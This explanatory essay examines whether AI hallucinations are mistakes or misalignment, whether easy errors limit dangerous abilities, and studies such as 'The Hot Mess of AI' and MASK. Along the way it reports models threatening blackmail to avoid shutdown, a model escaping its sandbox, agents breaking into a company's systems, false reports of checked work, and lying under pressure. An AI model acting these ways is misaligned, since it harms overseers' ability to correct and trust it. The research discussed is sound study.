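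Other proposals make different distinctions. In a comment included in *Don't call it AI alignment*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, was content to use "AGI existential safety" for making the arrival of AGI go well until somebody found a better name. *“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes "Aimability" for getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal and "Goalcraft" for choosing the goal. A chatbot that never learned a date has not failed at either. Its author polled people on Twitter, and they split about evenly over which of the two "alignment" meant.

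"Alignment" also probably never had a pure meaning to protect. Christiano denied that it ever meant only that AI does not kill everyone. He first met the word in Stuart Russell's phrase "value alignment", which meant matching an AI's goals to human values. MIRI's early definition was a system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Yudkowsky has used the word for all the research needed to make running a very advanced AI turn out well, which Christiano thought an "absolutely terrible" definition because practically anything might count. Another participant blamed Christiano himself for giving an established word a new and narrower meaning in 2018. If that is right, supporters of the narrow sense have to argue that it is useful, because they cannot claim that it came first.

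A new word might not keep its meaning for long either. In October 2022, Soares wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* that the meaning of "alignment" was shifting and that he might need a replacement word. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes a researcher who said he just did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Its author thought the same researcher might have said the reverse five years earlier.

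*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes a similar drift in the word "safety". It borrows "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It later included milder acts, such as unintentional ones, and new kinds of act, such as adults shunning a colleague. Such widening helps people recognise suffering they used to overlook, but it can also make the worst cases seem trivial.

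Fearnley and Habli start from the engineer's idea of safety, which concerns unacceptable risks to human health, property and the environment. They count both systemic injustice and extinction by AI as later additions to that idea. By their account, Yudkowsky's preferred meaning is as much a product of creep as the one he objects to. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also rejected his account of the history. She told Albergotti that AI safety had always covered a broad range of issues and that some people now wanted to narrow it.

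### Why keep them together

Some opponents of the separation focus on the people harmed. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects to reserving "safety" for the risk of extinction, because this implies that discrimination by an AI system used in law enforcement is not a safety issue for the people it affects. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks. Both discuss how severe a harm is, but the same reasoning applies to its cause. Someone who misses a deadline for benefits because a chatbot gave the wrong date loses the same money whether the chatbot lacked the correct information or had learned to present guesses as fact.

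This is a good reason to have one word for all of the harm, and "harm" is already that word. It is a weaker reason to call all of it misalignment. The person who missed the deadline would presumably like the chatbot to stop giving wrong dates, and its developers need to know why it gives them to fix the problem.

A second group of opponents doubts that anyone can tell whether a model's error is a mistake or the result of a wrong aim. Developers do not write a language model's aims into it, so they cannot find them by reading its code. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) raises the more basic difficulty that an AI may not share human concepts at all. Its example is Isaac Asimov's rule that no robot may injure a human being. If nothing in the system corresponds to "injury", people cannot give it that rule. The same difficulty affects descriptions of what a model has learned.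 Saying that a chatbot aims at approval instead of truth assumes that "approval" and "truth" accurately describe what training produced in it.

The names can also lead people to believe more than the evidence supports. *Dreams of AI alignment*, by a researcher who had been writing about the subject since 2018, argues that technical words such as "reward" carry undeserved connotations, and that much of the case for AI accidents amounts to "subtle word games". The term "wrong aim" is open to this criticism, since it can suggest that a system is scheming when it has only learned a habit. But people often gather evidence about things they cannot observe directly. If the hotel chatbot gives the right opening time to guests who express no preference and the wrong one to guests who want an early swim, that difference is evidence of what it learned to do, whatever we call it.

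The remaining objection accepts that mistakes differ from wrong aims but holds that hallucinations can be either. Brennan and *Epistemic Traps* both count a trained tendency to guess as a wrong aim. If they are right, a model that invents a date because it guesses when in doubt shows a wrong aim, while one that invents a date out of ignorance, with no sense of doubt, makes a mistake. Many hallucinations, like the invented court case, come from both guessing and ignorance.

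Brennan's readers proposed other ways to draw the distinction. One thought the training text made overconfidence predictable. Encyclopedias and expert books are written by people who mostly know their subjects, so a model that copies their tone sounds sure of itself even when it lacks the knowledge to justify it. Another reader blamed the companies, arguing that if a company knows its training rewards bluffing and keeps it because users prefer confident answers, the AI is aligned with the company and the company is misaligned. That charge depends on what the company knew and wanted, but it is a useful reminder that an aim is wrong only relative to somebody, since a bluffing chatbot could be doing what its developer wants while failing its user.

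People who favor the separation can accept most of this if they apply the two terms to the causes of errors rather than to the errors themselves. A doctor can say that a patient fell because of poor eyesight and a loose carpet without deciding which kind of fall it was. Both "hallucinations are misalignment" and "hallucinations are just mistakes" would still be too crude.

### The objection about buggy code

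The reader who asked Brennan about ordinary software bugs pointed out a problem with using "misalignment" so broadly. A payroll program that pays everyone a day late because a programmer typed the wrong number does not do what the employer wants, so in the broad sense it is misaligned, as is every other faulty program.

Someone who prefers the broad sense of "misalignment" could limit it to systems that learn their behaviour from data. A programmer can find and correct a wrong number in a payroll program, but nobody wrote a line of code that makes a chatbot bluff. That difference justifies excluding ordinary bugs, but the limited definition would still count a chatbot's error about a date it never learned as misalignment.

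Keeping the word for machines that behave as if they were hostile, as the reader wanted, is too strict. Neither the boat-racing agent that drove in circles for points nor a chatbot that flatters its users is hostile, but both learned to pursue something their makers did not want. The narrow sense works better because it includes the boat-racing agent and leaves out the payroll program, which has no learned tendencies.

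Another reader suggested that everyone stop arguing about the border between mistakes and wrong aims and agree on a clear case. The reader's example was an Anthropic simulation in which models facing shutdown threatened to expose the extramarital affair of the person responsible for shutting them down. Agreement on blackmail would be welcome, but it would do little to settle the arguments people are having, which are about wrong dates and invented citations.

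### Großmann's proposal

In a November 2026 paper, Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence argues that alignment is poorly defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general, and that it would not be enough to keep society safe. To support the first claim, he notes that people use "misalignment" in two ways. Some compare a system's behaviour or objectives with a target, such as its developer's intentions, while others call a system misaligned because its actions cause harm.

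Großmann rejects the inference from harm to misalignment. An aligned system may cause harm by accident or because of outside events, and a misaligned system may happen to cause none. The word "intention" makes the inference too tempting because it can refer to an instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the user would have endorsed. Suppose a chatbot finds someone a cheap flight, and the airline goes bankrupt a week later. The traveller never intended to be stranded, so the result was unintended in one of these senses. If people choose the sense after they know the result, they can describe almost any failure as misalignment, and the term "misalignment" becomes what Großmann calls a "catch-all explanation".

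Großmann wants people to judge AI systems against intentions or other targets fixed beforehand, not in hindsight. He compares this to negligence law, where a court asks whether someone acted reasonably given what was knowable at the time. A bad result alone does not prove negligence, because even a careful driver can have an accident.

The comparison supports his point about timing but gives less support to those who want to separate mistakes from wrong aims. A negligent driver typically wants nobody to get hurt, so negligence is itself a kind of blameworthy mistake. The legal test separates harm that someone should have foreseen from harm that nobody could have, rather than mistakes from wrong aims.

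In his main example, an AI system invents the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2000, 17 years before Google researchers published it. Given the intentions and knowledge of that time, the system might reasonably count as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm to society, anyone who judged by consequences would have to call the original system misaligned, although nothing about it had changed. Their verdict could go from aligned in 2001 to misaligned in 2030, and back again if Transformers later turned out to do more good than harm.

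Großmann doubts that people could specify a target as broad as "human values". People disagree about values, and their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want. The right choice can also depend on facts that nobody knows yet. He imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds, which seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. Values also change, partly because of AI, since people who talk to chatbots every day may come to accept things they would once have refused. But he allows that people can specify narrow targets, such as keeping an agent to a list of approved actions. Giving the correct year of a treaty is also a very narrow target.

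### One wrong date under three targets

The wording of a developer's target affects what a wrong answer can show, as with the chatbot that dated the treaty of 1721 to 1719. Suppose the developer had written down before release that the chatbot should give the correct year. The answer missed that target whether the model had never learned the year, was guessing, or had the right year stored and failed to use it. Opponents of separating mistakes from wrong aims could accept this target, because the user got a wrong answer and nobody has to look for an aim. Supporters of the separation would have a clear test, but it would still treat ignorance and bluffing alike.

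Suppose the developer had written that the chatbot should name a year only when it was at least 90% sure, and otherwise say it did not know. A model that answered 1719 when it was 95% sure would have met this target and made an honest mistake, while one that gave the same answer when it was only 30% sure would have missed the target. This target would come much closer to satisfying people who want to separate mistakes from wrong aims. It would also suit those who regard guessing as a wrong aim, because it makes bluffing a failure even when the guess is right.

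The developer can't tell from one answer which model it has, but it could ask about many treaties and count the correct answers. If the chatbot gave years for 1,000 treaties and got 930 right, it would meet the target, though a few of the errors might be bluffs. If it got only 600 right, it might be giving years despite low confidence, or its confidence might be too high. Different training could fix the first problem, but the second is partly a lack of ability. Setting a target therefore doesn't settle whether a failure comes from a wrong aim or a mistake.

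People who care most about harm would complain instead that a target fixed in advance leaves out whatever nobody thought of. Großmann himself describes research on predictive policing, in which a system sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and the system responds by sending still more. This cycle can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. The system has made no false statement and may be doing exactly what its operator asked, so calling the problem a "mistake" or a "wrong aim" would not help the residents.

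Who writes the target also matters. If the developer had written only that users should come away satisfied, the answer 1719 would probably have met the target, since a user who cannot check the year has no reason to complain. Fixing the target beforehand protects users from a developer redefining success afterwards, but only if the developer publishes it while there is still time to object.

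## Whether easy mistakes limit dangerous abilities

Concluding that AI is weak because it made a silly mistake applies a rule that works well for people. An adult who cannot multiply seven by eight is unlikely to be good at calculus. Suppose strong students answer an easy question correctly 99% of the time and a hard one 50% of the time, while weak students manage 80% and 10%. A weak student is then 20 times as likely as a strong one to miss the easy question (20% against 1%), but only 1.8 times as likely to miss the hard one (90% against 50%). Missing the easy question is therefore much better evidence of weakness. But this calculation assumes that the same questions are easy for everyone, which may not be true of AI systems.

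### How people judge AI from its mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people apply this rule to AI anyway. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard each one was by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of them correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it did worse than people on the problems people found easy, and overall its results did not correlate with how hard people found a problem.

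The researchers then rewarded 911 participants for accurately predicting ChatGPT's results, and another 222 for predicting those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant estimated the chance of a correct answer to one problem, learned whether the same AI or person had solved a different problem, and then revised the estimate. Participants expected ChatGPT to struggle with problems that people find hard, but this link was only about half as strong as the one expected for a person. They lowered their estimates more when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

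The same rule can also lead people to overrate AI. In another experiment, 117 participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on the easy ones and 23% of the time on the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and other human touches, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, including the easy ones, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". A person who sees an AI pass a hard exam may therefore trust it to count letters, even if it does that badly.

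Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect with a real parenting chatbot. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by the chatbot. Half saw mistakes that a person might have made, and half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Explaining where in the car to install the seat and recommending a brand of baby food are both useless answers, but the second is stranger. After seeing the mistakes, 49% of the first group asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of the second. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the strangeness of its mistakes was a poor guide to its quality.

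Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, covered a much wider range of subjects, from law and literature to logic puzzles. They collected 18,972 judgements about pairs of questions from 79 tasks. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change it. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these changes and used it to estimate that people would revise their view 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. They also used it to predict that a right answer to a basic question about colour would rarely affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would often make them doubt the model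 they were judging.

Vafa and colleagues compared these estimated beliefs with what eight language models could do. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a person would use a model only if at least 99% confident that it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last, although the eight scores were close together (0.379 to 0.392). The researchers suggest that people who see larger models do well can become overconfident and trust them with questions that the models get wrong.

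*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews evidence that people both overestimate and underestimate AI, including a 2015 experiment in which people avoided an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. But *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that easy mistakes put people off more than hard ones. In that study, 577 American adults saw an AI tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded.

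The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to detect a gap of about five cents but could have missed a smaller one. Participants' general expectations of AI did fall more after easy failures. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept odd strengths and weaknesses if they can see the pattern, as they do with a calculator, which excels at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. Someone who had watched ten attempts could learn which diagrams the tool got wrong, but someone who sees one screenshot of a chatbot's mistake can't learn when it tends to fail.

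### How uneven current systems are

Researchers call this mixture of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that leading systems have surpassed human experts on a broad range of tasks with clear goals and checkable results, but that people are still ahead in several areas, including reliability over long tasks and calibration.

Counting letters is easy for people but awkward for a language model, because the model receives text in pieces that are often several letters long and has to know how a piece is spelled before it can count the letters in it. ChatGPT's failure to count the Rs in "strawberry" became so well known that Dreyfuss and Raux cited it alongside the same chatbot passing a business school exam. A developer can correct one famous example without giving a model the general skill, and similar failures continued with other words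 until at least August 2025, when GPT-5 miscounted the Bs in "blueberry". But this weakness need not limit an agent, which can write a one-line program to count the letters correctly.

Going along with a false premise is another old failure. In 2022, InstructGPT offered reasons for eating socks after meditating. Four years later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time on a test that the company had made harder, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the model's system card (the safety report published with a new model). On factual questions in several languages, it answered wrongly 12.1% of the time and "unsure" 55.2% of the time. Yet Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities.

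Two tests of another Claude model show the unevenness more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a rival model, credits Claude Fable 5.1 with 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law and health, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but still answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That figure is inferred from its net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with no penalty for refusals.

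Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rate is roughly two-thirds (22 out of 32). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but it avoided errors largely by declining to answer. It was not among the top three for net score, which means it cannot have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

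Factual reliability has improved. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score is now 54, even though the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. But a newer model is not always more reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. In the same round of testing, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it.

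GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is uneven in a different way. The table compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own results. OpenAI ran the first two attack tests without the safeguards it applies to the public version.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
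| ExploitGym | Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out what a program does without its source code | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complex technical work through typed commands | 57.9% | 37.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows across several applications | 41.4% | 18.1% |

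The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) cautioned that nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's figures when the model came out. A model might also do well on known flaws because it had read about them in training. To check for this, OpenAI tested Astra on flaws from the previous three months. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

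OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses the more advanced requests of this kind.

Astra still makes factual errors, but it is hard to say how many. OpenAI tested it on conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models, and found that it made substantially fewer errors than Sol. The company warned that these cases were unusually difficult, so the results do not give an everyday error rate. OpenAI's announcement also says that the rate on an "internal hallucination benchmark" fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, which The Next Web reported as the model's hallucination rate. But this benchmark appears to cover only false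 claims that a model makes about its own abilities. OpenAI describes a test of such claims on which Astra was three times less likely to err, and the two percentages differ by about that factor. If they come from that test, they do not measure how often Astra gets other facts wrong, such as dates.

These results show that ability is uneven across tasks. A system that fails at something easy for people may still be able to do something very few people can. The results do not establish that any system could cause a catastrophe. Astra did much worse on some kinds of practical work than on mathematics, so the argument that it will fail at carrying out long plans could still be right.

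### How small errors add up

The best reason to think that everyday errors limit dangerous abilities is that small errors can ruin a long job, as in the imaginary 500-step plan. A shorter plan is less likely to fail this way. If errors are independent, a system that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps about 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable does so about 90% of the time.

The same arithmetic affects a popular measure of progress. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person. An 80% horizon is much shorter, because systems fail less often on shorter tasks. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of success falls to 80% after about 22 steps and to 50% after about 69. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, the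 80% horizon will be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon less than a fiftieth. A system that could complete ten-hour tasks half the time would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes. People who warn of catastrophe should therefore be careful about citing 50% horizons when the plan they fear would have to work the first time.

These calculations treat every error as final, but a system may notice an error and repair it. Suppose a system errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%. If the system repairs only half of its errors, the chance is about 61%. Learning to notice mistakes can therefore help a system as much as learning to avoid them.

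How easily a system can notice a mistake depends on the task. When a program crashes, the agent that wrote it usually gets an error message. A chatbot that invents the date of a treaty gets no such signal, and if it never learned the date, thinking again may not help. The chatbot errors that people share online are mostly of this second kind, so they probably make AI seem worse at correcting itself than it is when it writes and runs code. An agent can also ignore the signal. OpenAI tested for false reports in coding tasks, such as claiming to have checked work that it hadn't, and Sol made them about four times as often as Astra.

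Repeated attempts also help, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. Sol solved 55.9% of the SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt, so with four independent attempts it would have solved about 96%. According to OpenAI, it solved only 68.7% within four, so it must often have failed repeatedly at the same tasks. Astra rose from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four. People who regard AI as weak have a point here, because repeated attempts will not give a system a necessary ability that it lacks.

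An attacker, however, may need only one success. Even the 500-step plan, with its 0.7% chance of success at 99% reliability, would have about a 48% chance of working at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Repeated attempts only help if the attacker can keep trying after a failure, which might alert the victim. A low success rate is still a poor guarantee of safety. Sol fails most ExploitGym problems, yet in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, while working on difficult problems from that test.

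### Which mistakes bear on danger

A model's average error rate can mislead, because a plan is affected only by errors in its own steps. If a model miscounts the letters in one word out of ten, that makes no difference to a plan that never requires it to count letters. A mistake is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the cause of the mistake would also affect the dangerous task.

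Losing track of a goal is a mistake of this kind. OpenAI says its earlier models sometimes treated a new message as a new goal and forgot the original request. When a long session filled a model's working memory, the model summarised what it had done, and the summary could leave out why an earlier attempt had failed. A system with these faults would struggle with almost any long plan, whatever the subject. OpenAI reports that Astra keeps to the original task better and can keep notes and search its earlier work. Searchable notes are a crude substitute for the lasting memory that LeCun found missing, but they might be enough for some plans.

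Whether inventing facts would hold an AI system back depends on how soon it discovers its mistakes. Researchers might spend weeks on a laboratory experiment before discovering that it rested on a false belief, so a system that often made things up would be a poor guide to developing a new weapon. A hacker often learns within seconds that an attempt has failed and can try another. A chatbot's confident errors are therefore some evidence against the danger that it could help develop weapons, but very little against the danger that it could help break into computers.

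That evidence also applies only to the model that made the errors, or to others with the same weakness. OpenAI's leading model went from failing 44% of SRE-Bench tasks on its first attempt (GPT-5.6 Sol) to failing 12% (GPT-6 Astra). Anyone who had judged Astra by Sol's failures would have expected more than three times as many failures as it had.

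## Whether tests can tell a mistake from a wrong aim

A single wrong answer rarely reveals its cause. Researchers have therefore tried asking a model the same question many times, or asking it again after giving it a reason to lie, and looking for a pattern in the answers.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether extremely capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They reasoned that a system with a wrong aim should fail the same way every time, while a confused system should fail differently each time. They did the work through a fellowship programme at Anthropic in the summer of 2025.

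To measure this, they used a formula from statistics that splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Dividing the variance by the total error gives variance's share of the error, from 0 to 1. The share is 0 if the model repeats the same error every time, and 1 if its answers scatter but are right on average.

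Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. Write a choice of A as (1, 0, 0, 0), a choice of B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and measure error by squared distance. A model that always picks B has a bias² of 1² + 1² = 2 and a variance of 0, so none of its error is variance. A model that picks evenly at random has an average answer of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Its bias² is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Each of its choices also lies at a squared distance of 0.75 from the average, so its variance is 0.75 and half its error is variance. (For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a related formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, but the squared version gave similar results.)

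The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also tried to fix real software bugs and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each.

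On every task, the share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions could explain this, since they take longer and probably also produce more scattered errors. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question at the median length of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more scattered. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the link with long tasks their most robust finding.

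Another critic on LessWrong accepted this correlation but doubted that it reveals anything about the models. A short argument may make only one or two of a question's answers look plausible, while a long argument could make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then spread over more answers because of the question itself, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty but not for this effect of argument length.

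The results on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy general knowledge questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They interpret this as a sign that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

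### False beliefs that look like wrong aims

Hägele and colleagues treat errors that come mostly from bias as "systematic misalignment", meaning the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But a model can also be consistently wrong because it has learned something false. Suppose its training text repeatedly gave 1719 as the date of a treaty signed in 1721. If asked 30 times for the year, the model would answer 1719 every time, and all its error would be bias, even if it was trying to give the right date. On knowledge tests such as GPQA, a repeated wrong answer seems much more likely to come from a false belief than from a wrong aim.

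The measure can also make a wrong aim look like confusion. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly 99 times out of 100 and deliberately picks B the other time. Its bias² is 0.0002 and its variance is 0.0198, so 99% of its error is variance. It therefore counts as much more "incoherent" than the model that picks at random, for which variance was only 50% of the error.

Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias. A model may depart from its training objective, or the objective itself may differ from what the developers wanted. The boat-racing agent that circled for points is an example of the second. The researchers believe that this second source played little part in their own tasks, because each had a clear correct result, but they worry that it would account for most of the error where developers specify the objective badly. We can therefore learn little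 from their experiments about one of the main ways training is thought to produce wrong aims.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, makes a related criticism of the experiment with the mathematical surface. It argues that the smaller models strayed from the right path because they lacked the ability to follow it, not because they tended to aim at something else. The decrease in bias as models grew therefore doesn't show whether a superintelligent system would have the right aim.

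In the same post, the critic objects to measuring variance as a share of total error. If a model had a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, almost all its error would be variance, but the total would be so small that the model could still pursue a goal very effectively. The critic asks why anyone should find the high share reassuring. A commenter added that good players of some games deliberately vary their moves. Someone trying to win at rock, paper, scissors may choose at random, which produces a lot of variance even though the aim stays the same.

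The critic also thought the paper's abstract reported the results on model size selectively. The abstract says larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but the critic found that in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of error due to variance fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group.

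Another commenter defended the research. As this commenter described Yudkowsky's view, AI systems will become good at achieving things in general before training has firmly settled what they should achieve. Such a system would know the best way to reach its wrong goal and have little reason to act at random, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against this view. The critic replied that a deceptive system might behave well, apart from scattered errors, while people were measuring it. The defender thought it fairest to say that the experiments provide "extremely weak evidence" that more capable AI will be prone to confusion rather than scheming, and was glad that someone had found a way to study the question at all.

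The argument from scattered errors is strongest for a system that pursues its goal at every opportunity and much weaker for one that waits to act on it, which is the case many pessimists fear most.

### A change of name

Much of the quarrel was about the word "incoherent". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent is muddled and undermines its own efforts. Hägele and colleagues used the word for the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A reader who hears that advanced AI will be incoherent may conclude that it will be ineffective, although the experiments did not measure effectiveness. The same kind of equivocation is common in arguments about misalignment. One commenter compared this use of "incoherent" to a pattern described in a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", in which researchers name a new technical quantity after a familiar human trait and then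 announce discoveries about the trait.

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. In a reply under the post, one of them said that a more precise name for what they measured would be something like "cross-sample error-consistency". They had not studied how few errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related, although both could also be called coherence. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised to revise it.

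The current versions of the paper and blog post use "error-incoherence". The blog post now calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent", and it describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, where the original called them "evidence". But the paper's abstract still says that larger models are more incoherent in several settings, and the caption to its first figure still says that failures due to bias will look like misalignment.

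### How others retold the result

The headline of Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Says AI Is Too Stupid to Be Dangerous. Critics Disagree* (2026) presented the result as an argument that AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The article itself was more careful, describing AI that fails like a confused intern instead of a calculating mastermind and reporting that alignment researchers drew the opposite lesson. But the experiments did not show that AI was stupid, because a model can make very few errors even if a high share of them come from variance.

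The researchers had not called such systems safe either. Their original blog post, as the LessWrong critic quoted it, said that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI" and that industrial accidents can do serious harm. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. When they revised the list of implications, they replaced the warning about unpredictable AI with a paragraph on the limits of their method, so the post contained less that contradicted a reassuring headline.

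Others also found comfort in the paper. The notes to Heliox's podcast episode *The Comfort of Chaos* describe relief and call the paper "a permission slip". But Geeky Gadgets' *Smarter AI Fails in Worse Ways New Research Reveals* treated the same experiments as bad news. So did a newsletter, *The Smarter AI Gets, the Less You Can Trust It*, which said that smarter models fail more unpredictably on the tasks that matter.

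The alarmed versions rely on the mixed findings about model size, and they can also mislead by treating the share of error that comes from variance as if it were the amount of variance. Suppose a small model has an error score of 40, with 20 from variance, and a larger model has a score of 10, with 8 from variance. The share has risen from 50% to 80%, but the larger model's answers are more accurate and less scattered.

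Tech Policy Press published a more careful discussion in May 2026, after the researchers had presented the paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) warned that the claim was about to enter discussions of governance. She took it to imply that organisations should prevent accidents instead of constraining wrong goals, and she argued that the evidence did not support this. The researchers had compared a model's answers with each other and with an answer key. Those comparisons cannot show whether a model's answers keep matching the facts in a hospital or a government office, where the situation keeps changing and there is no answer key.

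Kinne's objection to the evidence is sound, but the paper behind the "too stupid" headline made a milder recommendation than the one she rejected. The researchers suggested paying more attention to accidents while keeping defences against coherent malicious behaviour. They also said that their results make research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, which are one source of wrong aims, relatively more important.

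### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark, on which Ren and colleagues found that models often contradict their own beliefs, repeats questions and also changes their circumstances. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. A human-written prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer without openly telling it to lie. For example, the model may be drafting a press statement or a grant proposal for someone who would benefit from the misstatement. The researchers avoided stock names like "ABC Company", which might make a prompt look like a test.

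To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the same claim three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. Another language model then identifies the position taken in each reply. The researchers class the tested model as having no belief if its neutral answers conflict, and as evasive if it avoids the issue under pressure, and they count neither as lying.

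This procedure scores accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth, and scores honesty separately by comparing its statement with its belief. A chatbot that believes the treaty dates from 1719, and keeps saying so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. It is accurate but has lied if it gives the correct date, 1721, when asked neutrally but writes 1719 in a client's press statement.

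Models that were about equally accurate could differ widely in honesty. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B had accuracy scores of 72.5% and 72.1%, but Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Llama in 28%. Llama was still openly honest in only 21.6% of cases, and in most of the rest it evaded the issue or had no consistent belief. No model in the study was openly honest even half the time.

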